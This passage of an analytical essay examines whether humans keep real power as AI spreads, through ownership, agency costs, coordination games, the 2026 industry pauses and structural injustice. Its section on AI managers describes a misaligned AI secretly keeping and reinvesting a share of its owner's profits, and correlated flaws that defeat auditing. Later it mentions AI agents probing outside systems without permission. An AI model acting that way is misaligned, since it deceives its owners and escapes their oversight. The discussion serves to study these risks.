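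The technology treadmill that Cochrane described for farmers can force firms to use AI without forcing their owners to give up the final say. An owner who has to automate her accounts to match a rival's prices can still sell the company or replace the system. Competition would take that power away too only if firms whose owners keep it did noticeably worse.

Regulation can remove the disadvantage of keeping control of AI by requiring every firm to do it. Large airliners must carry at least two pilots, which is expensive, but no airline loses customers to a rival that flies with one. A similar rule for AI would lower output without putting careful firms at a disadvantage. The rule would work best if people could easily check whether a firm was obeying it, as they can by counting the pilots in a cockpit.

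Mowshowitz doubts that rules requiring human oversight would survive, because he expects them to be expensive, hard to enforce and under extreme pressure from places with looser rules. An AI could use a willing person as a front. Human supervisors have little reason to object if they know that they understand less than the AI and may be replaced if they slow it down. Cigna's doctors show that this last worry is realistic. But his argument is strongest against rules that require people to approve every decision. A rule requiring that an identifiable person be able to shut down a company's AI would cost less and be easier to test.

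Competition between states is harder to regulate because no authority stands above them. The commenter who compared the two companies extended his example to two countries, one that spends heavily on supporting people who no longer work and another that spends everything on power. A small difference in growth might eventually give the second country a much larger army.

A stronger country cannot always conquer a weaker one, however. North Korea has survived next to a far richer South Korea, partly because attacking a state with nuclear weapons is dangerous. A country that kept people in charge could grow more slowly and still survive as long as it could deter an attack. It would be in danger if faster AI research let a rival destroy or disable its weapons before it could respond, because a lead of a few months might then be decisive.

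War also provides the clearest case of control that is too slow. Many warships carry the Phalanx, a gun that can detect an incoming missile and fire without human approval. A crew that insisted on approving each shot might lose the ship. But the officers decide when to switch the gun to automatic, and they can switch it off again. They keep control over the weapon without approving each shot, while losing almost no speed.

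## Do ownership and office keep giving real power?

An owner or a minister who delegates to AI needs assurance that the systems, and the people around them, will still act on her decisions. The officers of a warship have this kind of assurance when they leave the shooting to a machine, because it stops when they switch it off. Davidson expects legal ownership and public office to provide it for owners and ministers, but Kulveit thinks both can become titles without real power.

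### Income after wages

Davidson's economic argument in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* starts from a world in which AI does all the work. Nobody earns wages, so companies' income goes to their owners, who are human. Most people may become poorer, but humans as a whole still receive all the income, and they can have AI invest it for them.

AI systems might earn wages. Davidson replies that companies can build more computers quickly, so the number of AI workers could grow until competition pushed their pay down to the cost of running them. If their pay stayed higher, states could tax it at more than 50% and give the money to people. He also sees no reason why competition should turn AI systems into owners, since a human owner who never interferes with her AI doesn't slow it down.

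Trammell and Patel (2025) go further in *Capital in the 22nd Century*. They argue that a shortage of labour now limits what owners can earn, just as hammers lose value when there are too few hands to use them. Robots that could do everything a person can would remove this limit, and almost all income would then go to the robots' owners. The families that saved most patiently would own a growing share of the economy and eventually, perhaps, whole galaxies. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an essay that became part of *The Intelligence Curse*, also predicts that AI that replaces labour will entrench those who already have power.

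Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, compare plans for sharing capital by how much control over it they give people. The difference between income and control matters for the rich as well. Non-voting shares can pay dividends without giving their holders the say in the company that voting shares give, however small. Claassen (2021), in *Property and Political Power*, argues that property gives its holder political power only if she can decide how to invest it. By this standard, an heiress whose trustees invest her fortune gets no political power from it, even if she can spend her allowance as she likes.

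Davidson expects people to be more like investors than like the heiress. He compares their AI to today's venture capitalists, who invest other people's money, and thinks the AI would have to be badly misaligned to stop serving its clients.

### Property depends on the state

Ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it. Kulveit made this point in reply to Davidson and developed it in *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* (2026). He observes that owning something often means having a record in a state or company database. The record matters because the state can force others to respect it, and despotic governments have often ignored such records. According to Claassen, even the very rich in democracies leave it to the state to protect their property.

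*Dos Capital*, a reply to Trammell and Patel, objects that their forecast needs everyone to respect property claims forever and at any scale. Kulveit puts the chance that Trammell and Patel's central assumptions hold at around 1%. As an illustration, he notes that if a forecast needs ten assumptions and each is 60% likely, all ten hold in only 0.6% of cases. This calculation treats the assumptions as independent, although some, such as secure property and stable government, tend to go together.

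Davidson answered that property already depends entirely on the state, so the end of wages would not increase that dependence. A defender of Kulveit's view replied that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, but a pensioner who loses his pension may starve. Losing one's property would therefore be more serious without wages, but that does not make the loss more likely.

AI could also make governments more likely to seize private property. A government that seizes a factory today risks losing the managers and engineers who know how to run it. If AI runs the factory and the government can take over the AI too, production continues without them. The owners would then lose a protection much like the one that workers lose when nobody needs their work. But the power would pass to other people, the officials who ordered the seizure.

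Trammell and Ho describe how the wealthy enforce rules on one another. If one rich person evades tax today, the others' taxes pay for the courts that make him comply, and the others keep paying because the courts would do the same to them. They conclude that states could keep supporting people whose work has little value. Mutual enforcement might also protect owners who contribute nothing, as long as enough of them remained to enforce the rules.

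Owners can also lose rights while keeping their shares, because governments write the rules that give shares their powers. In an opinion piece, *Trump is driving capital out of capitalism*, Behar (2026) accuses the American government of stripping away the rights that come with a share, which include electing directors, asking for information and raising concerns with management.

In a review of a book by Maximilian Kasy, the economist David Autor (2026) endorses its comparison of AI to the enclosure of common land, which turned shared land into private property and enriched large landowners. AI companies have similarly gained control of creative works, personal information and records of what people do online. Autor calls this "a unilateral reallocation of property rights". The companies gained from this reallocation, but that does not protect them from a later one.

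### Investing in an economy that keeps changing

Secure property rights protect what people already own, but growth may come from things that do not yet exist. Kulveit doubts that an index fund, which buys a small stake in every company on a list, would solve this by growing with the economy. He refers to *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, an essay by the AI researcher Beren Millidge.

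Like Duvenaud, Millidge starts from the aristocrats who lost their dominance during the Industrial Revolution, but he explains in more detail how they lost it. Most of the growth came from factories, canals and railways, and it largely went to new firms. Many industrialists bought a single factory or mine with a small loan and then reinvested their profits, so they did not need the aristocrats' money for long. Index fund investors today are in a similar position, because their funds hold companies that are already large and miss most start-ups.

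*Let them eat Nvidia chips*, a review of Trammell and Patel's essay, adds that far fewer companies have listed their shares since 2021. Anthropic's listing would let ordinary investors buy its shares, but earlier investors have made most of the gains so far.

Millidge thinks that even small losses to newcomers are enough to shrink the position of existing owners. If they lose 1% of their share in each round of growth, they hold half the economy after 69 rounds. He thinks less than half of the value actually goes to existing owners. If they lost half their share each round, they would own less than 1% of the economy after seven rounds.

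Humanity's share shrinks in this way only if the newcomers are AI systems that can keep some of what they earn. A commenter on Davidson's post argued that the rules that stop most people from buying shares in private companies exclude AI systems at least as strictly. Such rules would concentrate wealth among the humans who have access. The defender of Kulveit's view suggested that an AI inside a successful company could copy itself and expand quickly, but the commenter could not see why it would outgrow a human who had the same access and her own AI help.

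Millidge sees little commercial reason to build AI that works for itself. He expects such AI to come from mistakes, hostile people, or companies giving their systems slightly more autonomy each year. He also expects humans to grow much richer as their share declines. One reader objected that the heirs of the European nobility are still rich on average, and another replied that this average leaves out families that did not survive, such as the French royal family and the Qing dynasty. Even if the heirs are rich on average, that does not contradict a forecast of relative disempowerment.

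### The example of the British crown

Someone can also receive an income in name only. Kulveit traces Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, back through a chain of organisations to the customs collectors of the thirteenth century. The king then had a large say in what they collected and could spend the money, but he no longer has either power. Kulveit thinks AI systems could similarly earn money in the name of human owners who have very little say in how the systems earn or use it.

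A commenter objected that kings lost their power through violence and the fear of it, not through unnoticed drift. Charles I defied Parliament, lost a civil war and was executed. James II also defied Parliament and lost his throne to a rival who accepted stricter limits. After the American and French revolutions, British kings peacefully gave up most of the power they had left, but they knew that Louis XVI had been executed. In the commenter's view, the equivalent for AI would be a violent takeover of some countries followed by a bloodless surrender in the others, which is much closer to the usual story of AI catastrophe than to gradual disempowerment.

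Later history supports Kulveit more than this objection implies. In 1834, William IV dismissed his government and made Robert Peel prime minister. Peel's opponents kept their majority in the House of Commons even after an election, so he resigned within months. The king had to take back the ministers he had dismissed, though nobody had taken up arms. He still had the legal right to choose his ministers, but he could not govern without a majority to vote for taxes and laws.

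William's formal power failed because people with power of their own refused to cooperate. An AI that always obeyed its owner would not refuse her, so ownership might even give her more real power than it does now.

### Whom an institution's AI serves

Much then depends on whom the AI obeys. Kulveit assumes a government's or company's AI would serve the institution, not the person at its head. He thinks leaders are often closer to servants of their institutions even now. A chief executive, for example, enjoys money and status but has to keep the company growing.

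He poses a dilemma about the American government. If its AI served the state in general, officials would end up just approving what the AI proposed. If its AI served the president personally, the republic would become a dictatorship, and both the state and its citizens would resist.

Davidson asks why people in office would let an AI put the state above them, and why an AI that served the state would abandon the state's official goals, such as protecting its people. Greenblatt similarly expects people who run organisations to be too shrewd to hand control to an AI that pursues a mission regardless of what they want. He adds that companies exist to benefit their shareholders, who gain nothing from losing power.

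Kulveit's dilemma also leaves out a middle course. An AI could obey the president within the law, the courts when they overruled him, and the legislature when it changed the law. Human civil servants are already supposed to work this way. People would lose control of such an AI only if they could no longer change its instructions, or if they stopped trying. Shareholders have long had the right to replace the people who run their companies, so their experience provides some evidence of how much real power a formal right of control gives.

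### Owners and managers

The lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means argued in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932) that this right had become weak. They studied the 200 largest American companies outside finance. In 44% of them, which held 58% of the group's wealth, no shareholder owned enough to control the company, so the managers did. The largest shareholder in the Pennsylvania Railroad owned well under 1% of it. An owner with so small a stake has little reason to organise a revolt against the managers, because she would pay for it herself and the other shareholders would get nearly all of the benefit.

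Michael Jensen and William Meckling built a theory of agency costs on this problem in *Theory of the Firm* (1976). A manager who owns his whole company bears the full cost of a needlessly grand $100,000 office. If he first sells 90% of the shares, the same office costs him $10,000 and the other shareholders $90,000, so he is more likely to want it. Investors who foresee this pay less for the shares. Jensen and Meckling define the agency cost as the sum of what owners spend on monitoring the manager, what he spends on reassuring them, and the loss that remains because he still does not act entirely in their interest.

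Estimates of the loss vary widely. *Measuring Agency Costs over the Business Cycle* (Westermann, 2017) uses a model in which managers take part of their company's net income for themselves. Most of the harm comes from the half of companies where managers take the most, an average of 0.8% of net income. Westermann calculates that this lowers the total value of companies by 1.7%, slightly more in booms and slightly less in recessions.

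*Firm Value and Managerial Incentives* (2000) gives a much larger figure. It compares the market value of listed companies, relative to their assets, with that of hypothetical companies that have the same characteristics but maximise their value. The average company falls about 16% short of this maximum. That gap may reflect managers' poor judgement as well as their selfishness.

Even at 16%, shareholders keep most of the value of their companies. They have thus been able to hold great wealth despite weak control over managers, which supports Davidson's view. But neither estimate measures who decides what the companies do. A company can pay reliable dividends while its managers choose which products to make and which politicians to lobby, so shareholders may have kept the income without much control.

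Owners sometimes give up control because it is profitable. Many scholars want company law to strengthen shareholders against managers, for example by banning shares with extra votes. *Principal Costs* disputes this, arguing that owners who interfere make costly mistakes too.

Founders with special voting shares, such as Anthropic's seven, are in a stronger position than scattered investors. In *Vertical and Horizontal Agency Problems in Private Firms*, Gogineni, Linn and Yadav distinguish conflicts between owners and managers from conflicts between controlling and minority shareholders. Founders who run their own company largely avoid the first kind and can usually win the second. We can therefore infer little from Berle and Means's findings about whether these founders would lose power, at least until they hand management to AI.

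### When the manager is an AI system

An aligned AI manager could almost eliminate agency costs, because it would not want a lavish office and could report everything it did. One commenter on Millidge's essay imagined aristocrats who entered the Industrial Revolution with industrialists and workers devoted to making them richer, in numbers proportional to their capital. Such aristocrats would have had no trouble keeping their position.

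Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, give another reason why AI might strengthen owners. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that central planning fails because the knowledge it needs is scattered among many people. Scattered knowledge also gives managers some power over owners, because much of what managers know exists only in their heads. AI could record this knowledge and process far more of it than a head office can now. An owner might then make decisions she once had to leave to her branch managers.

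Millidge thinks owners could lose practical control long before they lost their shares. He expects AI managers to be faster and better informed than investors, to coordinate easily with one another, and to work in new industries that investors hardly understand.

Owners today rarely understand all of their managers' work, and they rely on outside checks. Auditors look for fraud, rivals buy badly run companies, and managers who steal can go to prison. Owners could test an AI manager in ways they can't test a human one, such as by exposing copies of it to thousands of invented temptations. But the threat of prison does not deter an AI manager, and if the same model runs the company, the auditor and the likely buyer, a single hidden flaw can defeat several checks at once.

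A misaligned AI might also reinvest what it takes, whereas human managers spend much of what they take. Suppose that the owner starts with all the capital, that all capital earns 10% a year, and that nobody spends anything. The AI secretly keeps a fixed share of the owner's profits and invests it at the same rate.

| Part of the owner's profits that the AI keeps | Years until the owner holds only half of the total |
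|---|---|
| 0.8% | about 950 |
| 16% | about 47 |
| 50% | about 15 |

The first row uses Westermann's figure for human managers, and the second uses the 16% shortfall only as an illustration. If an AI took no more than a human manager does, the owner would stay dominant for centuries. An AI that took twenty times as much would overtake her within a working lifetime, although her own wealth would have grown more than fortyfold by then.

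### What owners learn to want

Control is worth less to an owner if someone else shapes what she wants. In *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens*, Kulveit compares people facing much more capable AI to five-year-olds with their parents. Parents sometimes use pressure to change what a child wants, but often they only need to explain the consequences or offer something new. The law protects children from some kinds of influence, and Kulveit suggests that adults may come to need similar protection.

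Humans owning the AI that makes the content, which Davidson relies on, may not give them much control over culture. The defender of Kulveit's view imagined companies that compete to produce the most clickable posts, and none of their shareholders chooses the culture that results.

The commenter who described the kings' bloody defeats agreed that ideas also played some part, because writers such as Voltaire persuaded some aristocrats to support changes that weakened them. He thinks the French court read Voltaire because the defenders of aristocracy had nobody as witty, and that AI would end this shortage of talent. Even if groups on the side of humans funded only 1% of the AI producing content, he thinks their content might be about as engaging as everyone else's, and people would prefer the content that took their side. His argument assumes that, beyond some point, extra money does little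 to make content more engaging. It also assumes that people would still prefer to hear their own side, but earlier content might already have changed which side they considered their own.

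## Would the winners see the danger and stop it?

Owners and officials might keep their power if they saw in time that competition threatened it and agreed to slow down. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson expects they could do this if researchers had solved alignment. He finds it hard to see concretely how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of the AI companies would end up disempowered.

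### Davidson's case for cooperation

Davidson expects truthful AI to warn these leaders in time. Only a few people would then have to agree, because few states and companies lead in AI, and governments can regulate the companies. The leaders would also deal with one another repeatedly, in what he calls an iterated prisoner's dilemma, and AI could help them coordinate. He cannot think of a specific choice that would lead to their deaths or a permanent loss of power. At worst, he suggests, they could retreat to bunkers or have their brains scanned while their AI systems competed ferociously, and collect the winnings afterwards.

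The bunker is a weak fallback because its occupants could not check what their AI systems were doing above ground. Davidson's argument about repeated dealings is more important, but he states it in one sentence and does not say when it holds.

### When repetition sustains cooperation

Suppose two AI companies, A and B, each choose every quarter whether to slow down or race. The invented numbers below show how much each gains in a quarter, with A's gain first.

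| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If they choose only once, A does better by racing, whatever B does. A gains 5 instead of 3 if B doesn't race, and 1 instead of 0 if B does. The same is true for B, so both race and gain 1, although both could have gained 3 if neither had raced.

Repetition lets each company punish the other. Suppose A slows down for as long as B does, but races forever once B has cheated, and B does the same. Let δ be the value that a company puts on a gain next quarter compared with the same gain now. It lies between 0 and 1, and it is lower for an impatient company or one that expects the game to end soon. Slowing down forever is worth 3/(1 − δ). Cheating brings 5 now and 1 in every later quarter, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation therefore pays if

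3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ), that is, if δ ≥ 1/2

A company that values next quarter's gains at 90% of this quarter's would have no reason to cheat.

This result requires that the companies don't know which round will be last. In a known last round, neither company fears punishment, so both race. Their choices in the round before it therefore can't change what happens in the last one, so both race there too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so they never cooperate.

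The companies must also be able to detect cheating. If A needs *k* quarters to discover that B is racing, B gains 5 in each of those quarters, and the condition becomes δ^*k* ≥ 1/2. If discovery takes a year, δ has to be at least 0.84.

Finally, punishment must still be possible once the cheating comes to light. Suppose there is a probability *p* that racing alone for one quarter gives a company a permanent lead, worth 5 in every later quarter. Cooperation then pays only if

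δ(1 − *p*) ≥ 1/2

If *p* is one half or more, no amount of patience is enough. This is the most doubtful condition for AI, because a company whose AI improves its own successors might turn a small lead into one that nobody can close. Only one round might then matter, even if the leaders met every month.

Even when all the conditions hold, cooperation is not certain. Two companies that each expect the other to race will both keep racing. Mistakes can also destroy an agreement. In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), the political scientist Robert Axelrod described computer tournaments won by tit for tat, a strategy that cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. If one of two players using it wrongly believes that the other has cheated, they can retaliate against each other indefinitely.

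Davidson could make a stronger argument by questioning the numbers. If truthful AI convinced A that A would lose control even if it won the race, racing alone might be worth only 2 to A instead of 5. A would then prefer to slow down whenever it trusted B to do so, even without a threat of punishment. But Davidson believes that owners of aligned AI would keep their power, and leaders who shared that belief would see less reason to slow down.

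### Why leaders might not agree

Krueger thinks some leaders would understand the danger and accept it. In his reply to Davidson, he imagines someone content to be rich and powerful for a hundred years and then let an AI take over. A person who discounts the future by 3% a year gives a loss a century away about a twentieth of the weight she would give it today. Truthful AI would not change her mind, because she has made no factual mistake. Krueger adds that people who take such bargains gain power in the short term, so others have to take them too or fall behind before they can benefit from being patient.

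Davidson considers a similar bargain, in which a group raises its relative status by 5% over twenty years and its later risk of doom by one percentage point. He doubts that most people would accept, because they will expect to live much longer and have excellent lives to lose. This is a good reply if doom means death, but a weaker one if the leaders would lose their influence and still live comfortably, since a person who mainly wants comfort would give up little.

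Krueger also points out that there is no clearly correct way to divide the gains from cooperation. Suppose company A is six months ahead of company B. A proposes that both work at half speed, which would preserve its lead. B proposes that A stop until B catches up. Either arrangement might be better for both than a race, but each company can hold out for the one it prefers, and the race continues while they argue. AI advisers could find more deals, but they could also make each side a tougher negotiator.

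The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes doubts that an AI adviser following its user's preferences would add any wisdom. A company head who wants to release the next model first will ask how to do that, and an obedient AI will help her, even if it is honest and does not flatter her. To change her plans, it would have to raise a question she had not asked and press her on it after she lost interest, and she might well choose an AI that did neither. Davidson's case is more convincing for leaders whose main concern is keeping power for a long time, because they would have a reason to ask about the danger.

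Davidson himself describes several of these difficulties in his story of misaligned AI that does not seek power. The elite in that story is a large and varied group of hundreds of company owners, senior staff at AI companies and government officials, and democratic checks and balances make it harder for them to reach an agreement. None of them expects to die, so their selfish reasons to act are weak. Some refuse to bargain with people they regard as wicked, even when both sides would gain, as has happened between Israelis and Palestinians.

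Verification also fails in the story. One country's AI cannot be sure that another country's AI will keep a promise unless it inspects all the training data and code. The other country refuses, because the inspecting AI might pass its secrets home. The other country would first need to verify the inspecting AI, which raises the same problem in reverse. The countries could make a binding commitment by giving an AI control of their armed forces, but people are still afraid to do that.

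Those who see the danger could build AI that shares their values and let it compete on their behalf. But in Davidson's story, they own less than 1% of the world's wealth. They might keep that share and still lose a vote on what to do with the rest.

Davidson accepts that coordination might be hard, but he expects power to be more concentrated than in his story, which would make an agreement easier. If he is right, the early winners are safest when there are few of them, and the public's loss of power helps these winners stay in power.

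### Pauses without an agreement

Leaders of the AI companies had several opportunities to restrain themselves in 2026. In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Under the new policy, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. A company can evidently drop a promise that binds only itself once keeping it becomes a disadvantage, though it might still keep an agreement that also bound its rivals.

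Anthropic later pledged to slow down, but only if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* dismisses this as a pledge the company would never have to keep, because at least one rival would refuse. But conditional promises also sustain cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The difficulty was that nobody had agreed how to check whether every rival was slowing down.

In July, the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* gave the idea of slowing down the name that leaders later used for it. Such a letter can reassure each company that others want to slow down too, but it cannot stop anyone from racing. By August, Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, thought the leading companies had more or less paused. He compared the moment to a caution flag in motor racing, when drivers slow down behind a safety car and may not overtake, but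 noted that the AI companies had no such formal agreement.

Several of the year's pauses were responses to incidents in which AI agents attacked or probed outside computer systems without permission. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its training, and Anthropic said it had suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models, at what it called a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

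Leaders slow down after a visible failure. A company has ordinary reasons to stop a system that breaks into other people's computers, including lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny. A slow loss of human influence might never produce such an incident.

Anthropic's next delay is better evidence of foresight. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. He argued that six weeks is substantial when American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. In Greenblatt's hypothetical race between two companies, where either may lead by up to three months, a six-week delay would lower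 a company's chance of finishing first from a half to about a quarter.

The actual sacrifice may have been smaller. According to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' abilities to safety and security work, but smaller research projects continued and would make up part of the lost time. Tech Trenches adds that Anthropic released two new models on 9 November, and that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the training start. Tech Trenches still believes there was some delay, because Anthropic had already disclosed one of more than a month in its prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

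Even a complete six-week stop would offset only a small part of the recent acceleration. WPXI reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, a year that included a six-week stop would still bring almost 1.8 times as much progress as a full year at the old pace.

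Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on the day the delay was announced, but we cannot infer from this what investors thought of the delay. An index provider was adding the company to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy the shares.

### Agreement among rivals

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei argued that AI had begun to accelerate its own development and that safety work needed time to catch up. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. His plan has three steps. First, companies would give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

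Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would admit evaluators too. This fits Davidson's expectation that a few powerful people can recognise a shared danger and respond quickly.

They agreed on much less than it first appeared. Elon Musk, who runs another leading AI company, endorsed the essay but said research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. A company that withholds its best models can still use them to build better ones, so the part of the race that could produce a decisive lead would continue. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, disagreed that the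 industry should slow down. UA.News points out that fewer new models would mean fewer orders for Nvidia.

The proposal also raised the question of who would benefit from slowing down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive, Amodei, proposed slowing it, and he doubts that the industry should regulate itself. Amodei may be entirely sincere, but holding every company to its present pace also tends to preserve the leader's advantage, and companies further behind could reasonably ask for something in return.

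Embedded evaluators could solve part of the verification problem. Amodei compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. An independent team might avoid the circle Davidson describes, because neither company would have to let a rival's AI inspect its own. But in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz writes that the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, because they also want to protect their intellectual property. So two companies under the same government face a mild form of the problem Davidson imagined between countries.

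OpenAI complained on 30 November that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. It suggested tying safety requirements to perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and promised to publish its own results over time. UA.News reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that companies calculate perplexity in different ways, which makes their results hard for outsiders to compare.

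In the same post, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how much smarter AI may become than people. They argued that humans could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system, which is close to what Kulveit and colleagues fear. So at least two of the early winners publicly recognise a danger that does not depend on misaligned AI. They did not say what governments should do or what would happen to a company that exceeded the limits, and Altman called the proposal a high-level idea.

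American competition law may prevent AI companies from slowing down together, even if they want to. It restricts agreements between rivals, and a joint decision to slow down could look like a cartel. According to UA.News, OpenAI asked members of Congress whether such a decision would be legal. Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination would need the government's support.

### Governments

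President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins" (Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). According to *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026), the White House did not want to lose its lead over China. Davidson expects governments to help by regulating companies, but in this case the companies' leaders asked for limits and Trump refused.

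At the end of September, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, external auditors and oversight by company boards, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is evidence that a government can quickly get fierce rivals to agree to the same text. But it is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a company that broke it would mainly risk its reputation. In prisoner's dilemma terms, the accord may make cheating easier to detect without adding much punishment.

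Amodei asked for legal penalties in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), the essay in which he announced Anthropic's delay. He proposed a federal law that would require testing and embedded evaluators, limit AI's role in building its successors, and stop companies from training or releasing models above certain capability levels without matching safeguards. Companies would also have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a two-week version of this rule, with exceptions for safety and security work.

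A law could make cooperation easier by punishing any company that raced, so that careful companies wouldn't have to race in response. Mowshowitz supports most of these ideas but worries that companies could meet the requirements only on paper. He says Anthropic already writes one safety framework to comply with California law and another that it actually follows.

A national law would not bind China. Berkowitz reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that the American and Chinese governments agreed in September to begin talks on AI by November. Before the November summit in Shenzhen, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times reports in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) that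 they had also agreed on a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. The summit was to be the third meeting between Trump and Xi in 2026, and officials expected a fourth in December.

The leaders of the two strongest AI powers therefore meet repeatedly, as Davidson's argument requires. A channel for reporting incidents could keep one side from mistaking an accident for an attack. That kind of error can destroy cooperation between players of tit for tat. But the measures Bessent described would not limit how fast either country develops AI, or let either inspect the other's training. At the September meeting, Trump had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted America to stay ahead.

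The United States and China are also far from agreeing on how to share the gains of slowing down. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* explains that Amodei wants to slow AI without letting China overtake the United States, so he supports restricting the chips and chipmaking equipment China can buy. Alberto reports that the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called his proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. Chinese leaders might value a slower race but still reject one that kept China permanently in second place.

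The United States could slow down without China for a while. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If Chinese developers kept their pace, that lead would allow four to eight delays as long as Anthropic's. Mowshowitz thinks the real advantage is larger. Either way, each delay would use up part of the lead, so a longer slowdown would eventually require Chinese developers to slow down too.

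## Are the early losses a structural injustice?

Some people are already losing work or influence because of AI, while others gain from the same changes. Young's theory should fit this early stage better than any later one, because there are still winners. But a loss is not unjust just because someone else profits from it. A baker who loses her customers to a better baker has suffered no injustice, so the theory has to explain how the losses from AI differ from hers.

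### Unemployment without a culprit

Wong (2025), in *Structural unemployment and structural injustice*, argues that large-scale job losses from automation can meet all of Young's conditions. Structural unemployment results from lasting changes in the economy, such as new machines or the relocation of factories, rather than from a recession or a gap between jobs. The argument covers only people who lose their jobs involuntarily and as part of a large group.

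Displaced workers lose more than their wages. The longer they are out of work, the fewer contacts they have who could help them find a job, and the more employers hold the gap against them. People who keep their jobs can lose too, because an employer who could replace them with a machine has less reason to raise their pay. Wong cites evidence that the threat of automation weakened American workers' bargaining power even when unemployment was very low. Meanwhile, consumers pay less, firms cut costs, and workers whose skills complement the machines may earn more.

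Wong thinks that in most cases nobody is to blame. Workers do not control which tasks firms automate, and many cannot afford to retrain. Firms have no duty to employ the same people forever, since both sides entered the arrangement for their own benefit.

Young Americans seeking work in the occupations most exposed to AI may be an early example, if AI is the reason firms are hiring fewer of them. Payroll records do not show what happened to the applicants firms turned away. A graduate who works in a café for six months and then becomes a programmer has lost some income but still has the means to develop her abilities. One who never gets a chance to learn any skilled trade is much closer to what Young describes.

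### Biased systems and influential tests

AI can also harm people without taking anyone's job. Lin and Chen (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in a Structurally Unjust Society*, call AI bias a structural injustice when AI systems combine with other social conditions to widen existing inequalities, so that some groups bear undeserved burdens and others get unearned benefits. Their main example is medicine. In the United States, cystic fibrosis, which mostly affects white people, gets 3.4 times as much research funding per patient as sickle cell anaemia, which is about as severe and mostly affects Black people. Developers choose which medical problems to work on partly by the money and data available, so diseases that already get attention are likely to get better AI too.

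Lin and Chen conclude that correcting the algorithm is not enough. Even if a system diagnosed every group of patients equally well, a rich hospital might use it to give its doctors a second opinion, while a poor hospital might use it to make up for a shortage of doctors. Patients at the two hospitals would get very different care.

This argument shows that AI can pass on old injustices, but not that replacing people with AI creates new ones. Himmelreich and Lim come closer to the second claim. AI research is so expensive that powerful companies usually decide which problems it addresses, and a rule that AI must treat similar people alike would not change that. Himmelreich and Lim want regulators to ask who makes the rules, by what process, and whether the people in charge can justify their power to those who live under it.

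*The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) examines the power to decide what counts as progress in AI. Developers rank their models using benchmarks, which are sets of test problems with a scoring method. High scores bring citations, customers and public trust, so researchers work on whatever the popular benchmarks measure. A few elite institutions create the most influential benchmarks, and competing on them takes computing power that small laboratories cannot afford.

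Branford and Kraft argue that this system produces four kinds of oppression that Young described. It is exploitative because researchers everywhere work to improve the scores, but large companies are best placed to profit from the results. It marginalises people who work on neglected problems, such as AI for languages with few speakers. Even highly skilled researchers are powerless to change the standards others judge them by. The tests also present a mostly Western view of the knowledge a model should have as if it were neutral, an example of what Young called cultural imperialism.

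Some of these losses are mild compared with Sandy's. A researcher with a university post who gets too few citations is hardly threatened with deprivation. The argument is stronger for the public, who have to rely on scores they cannot check. Branford and Kraft cite a review of 445 benchmarks for language models, more than half of which had either a contested definition of the ability they tested or no definition. An official who approves an AI system because of its score may therefore not know what the score measures.

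### Who could have prevented the harm?

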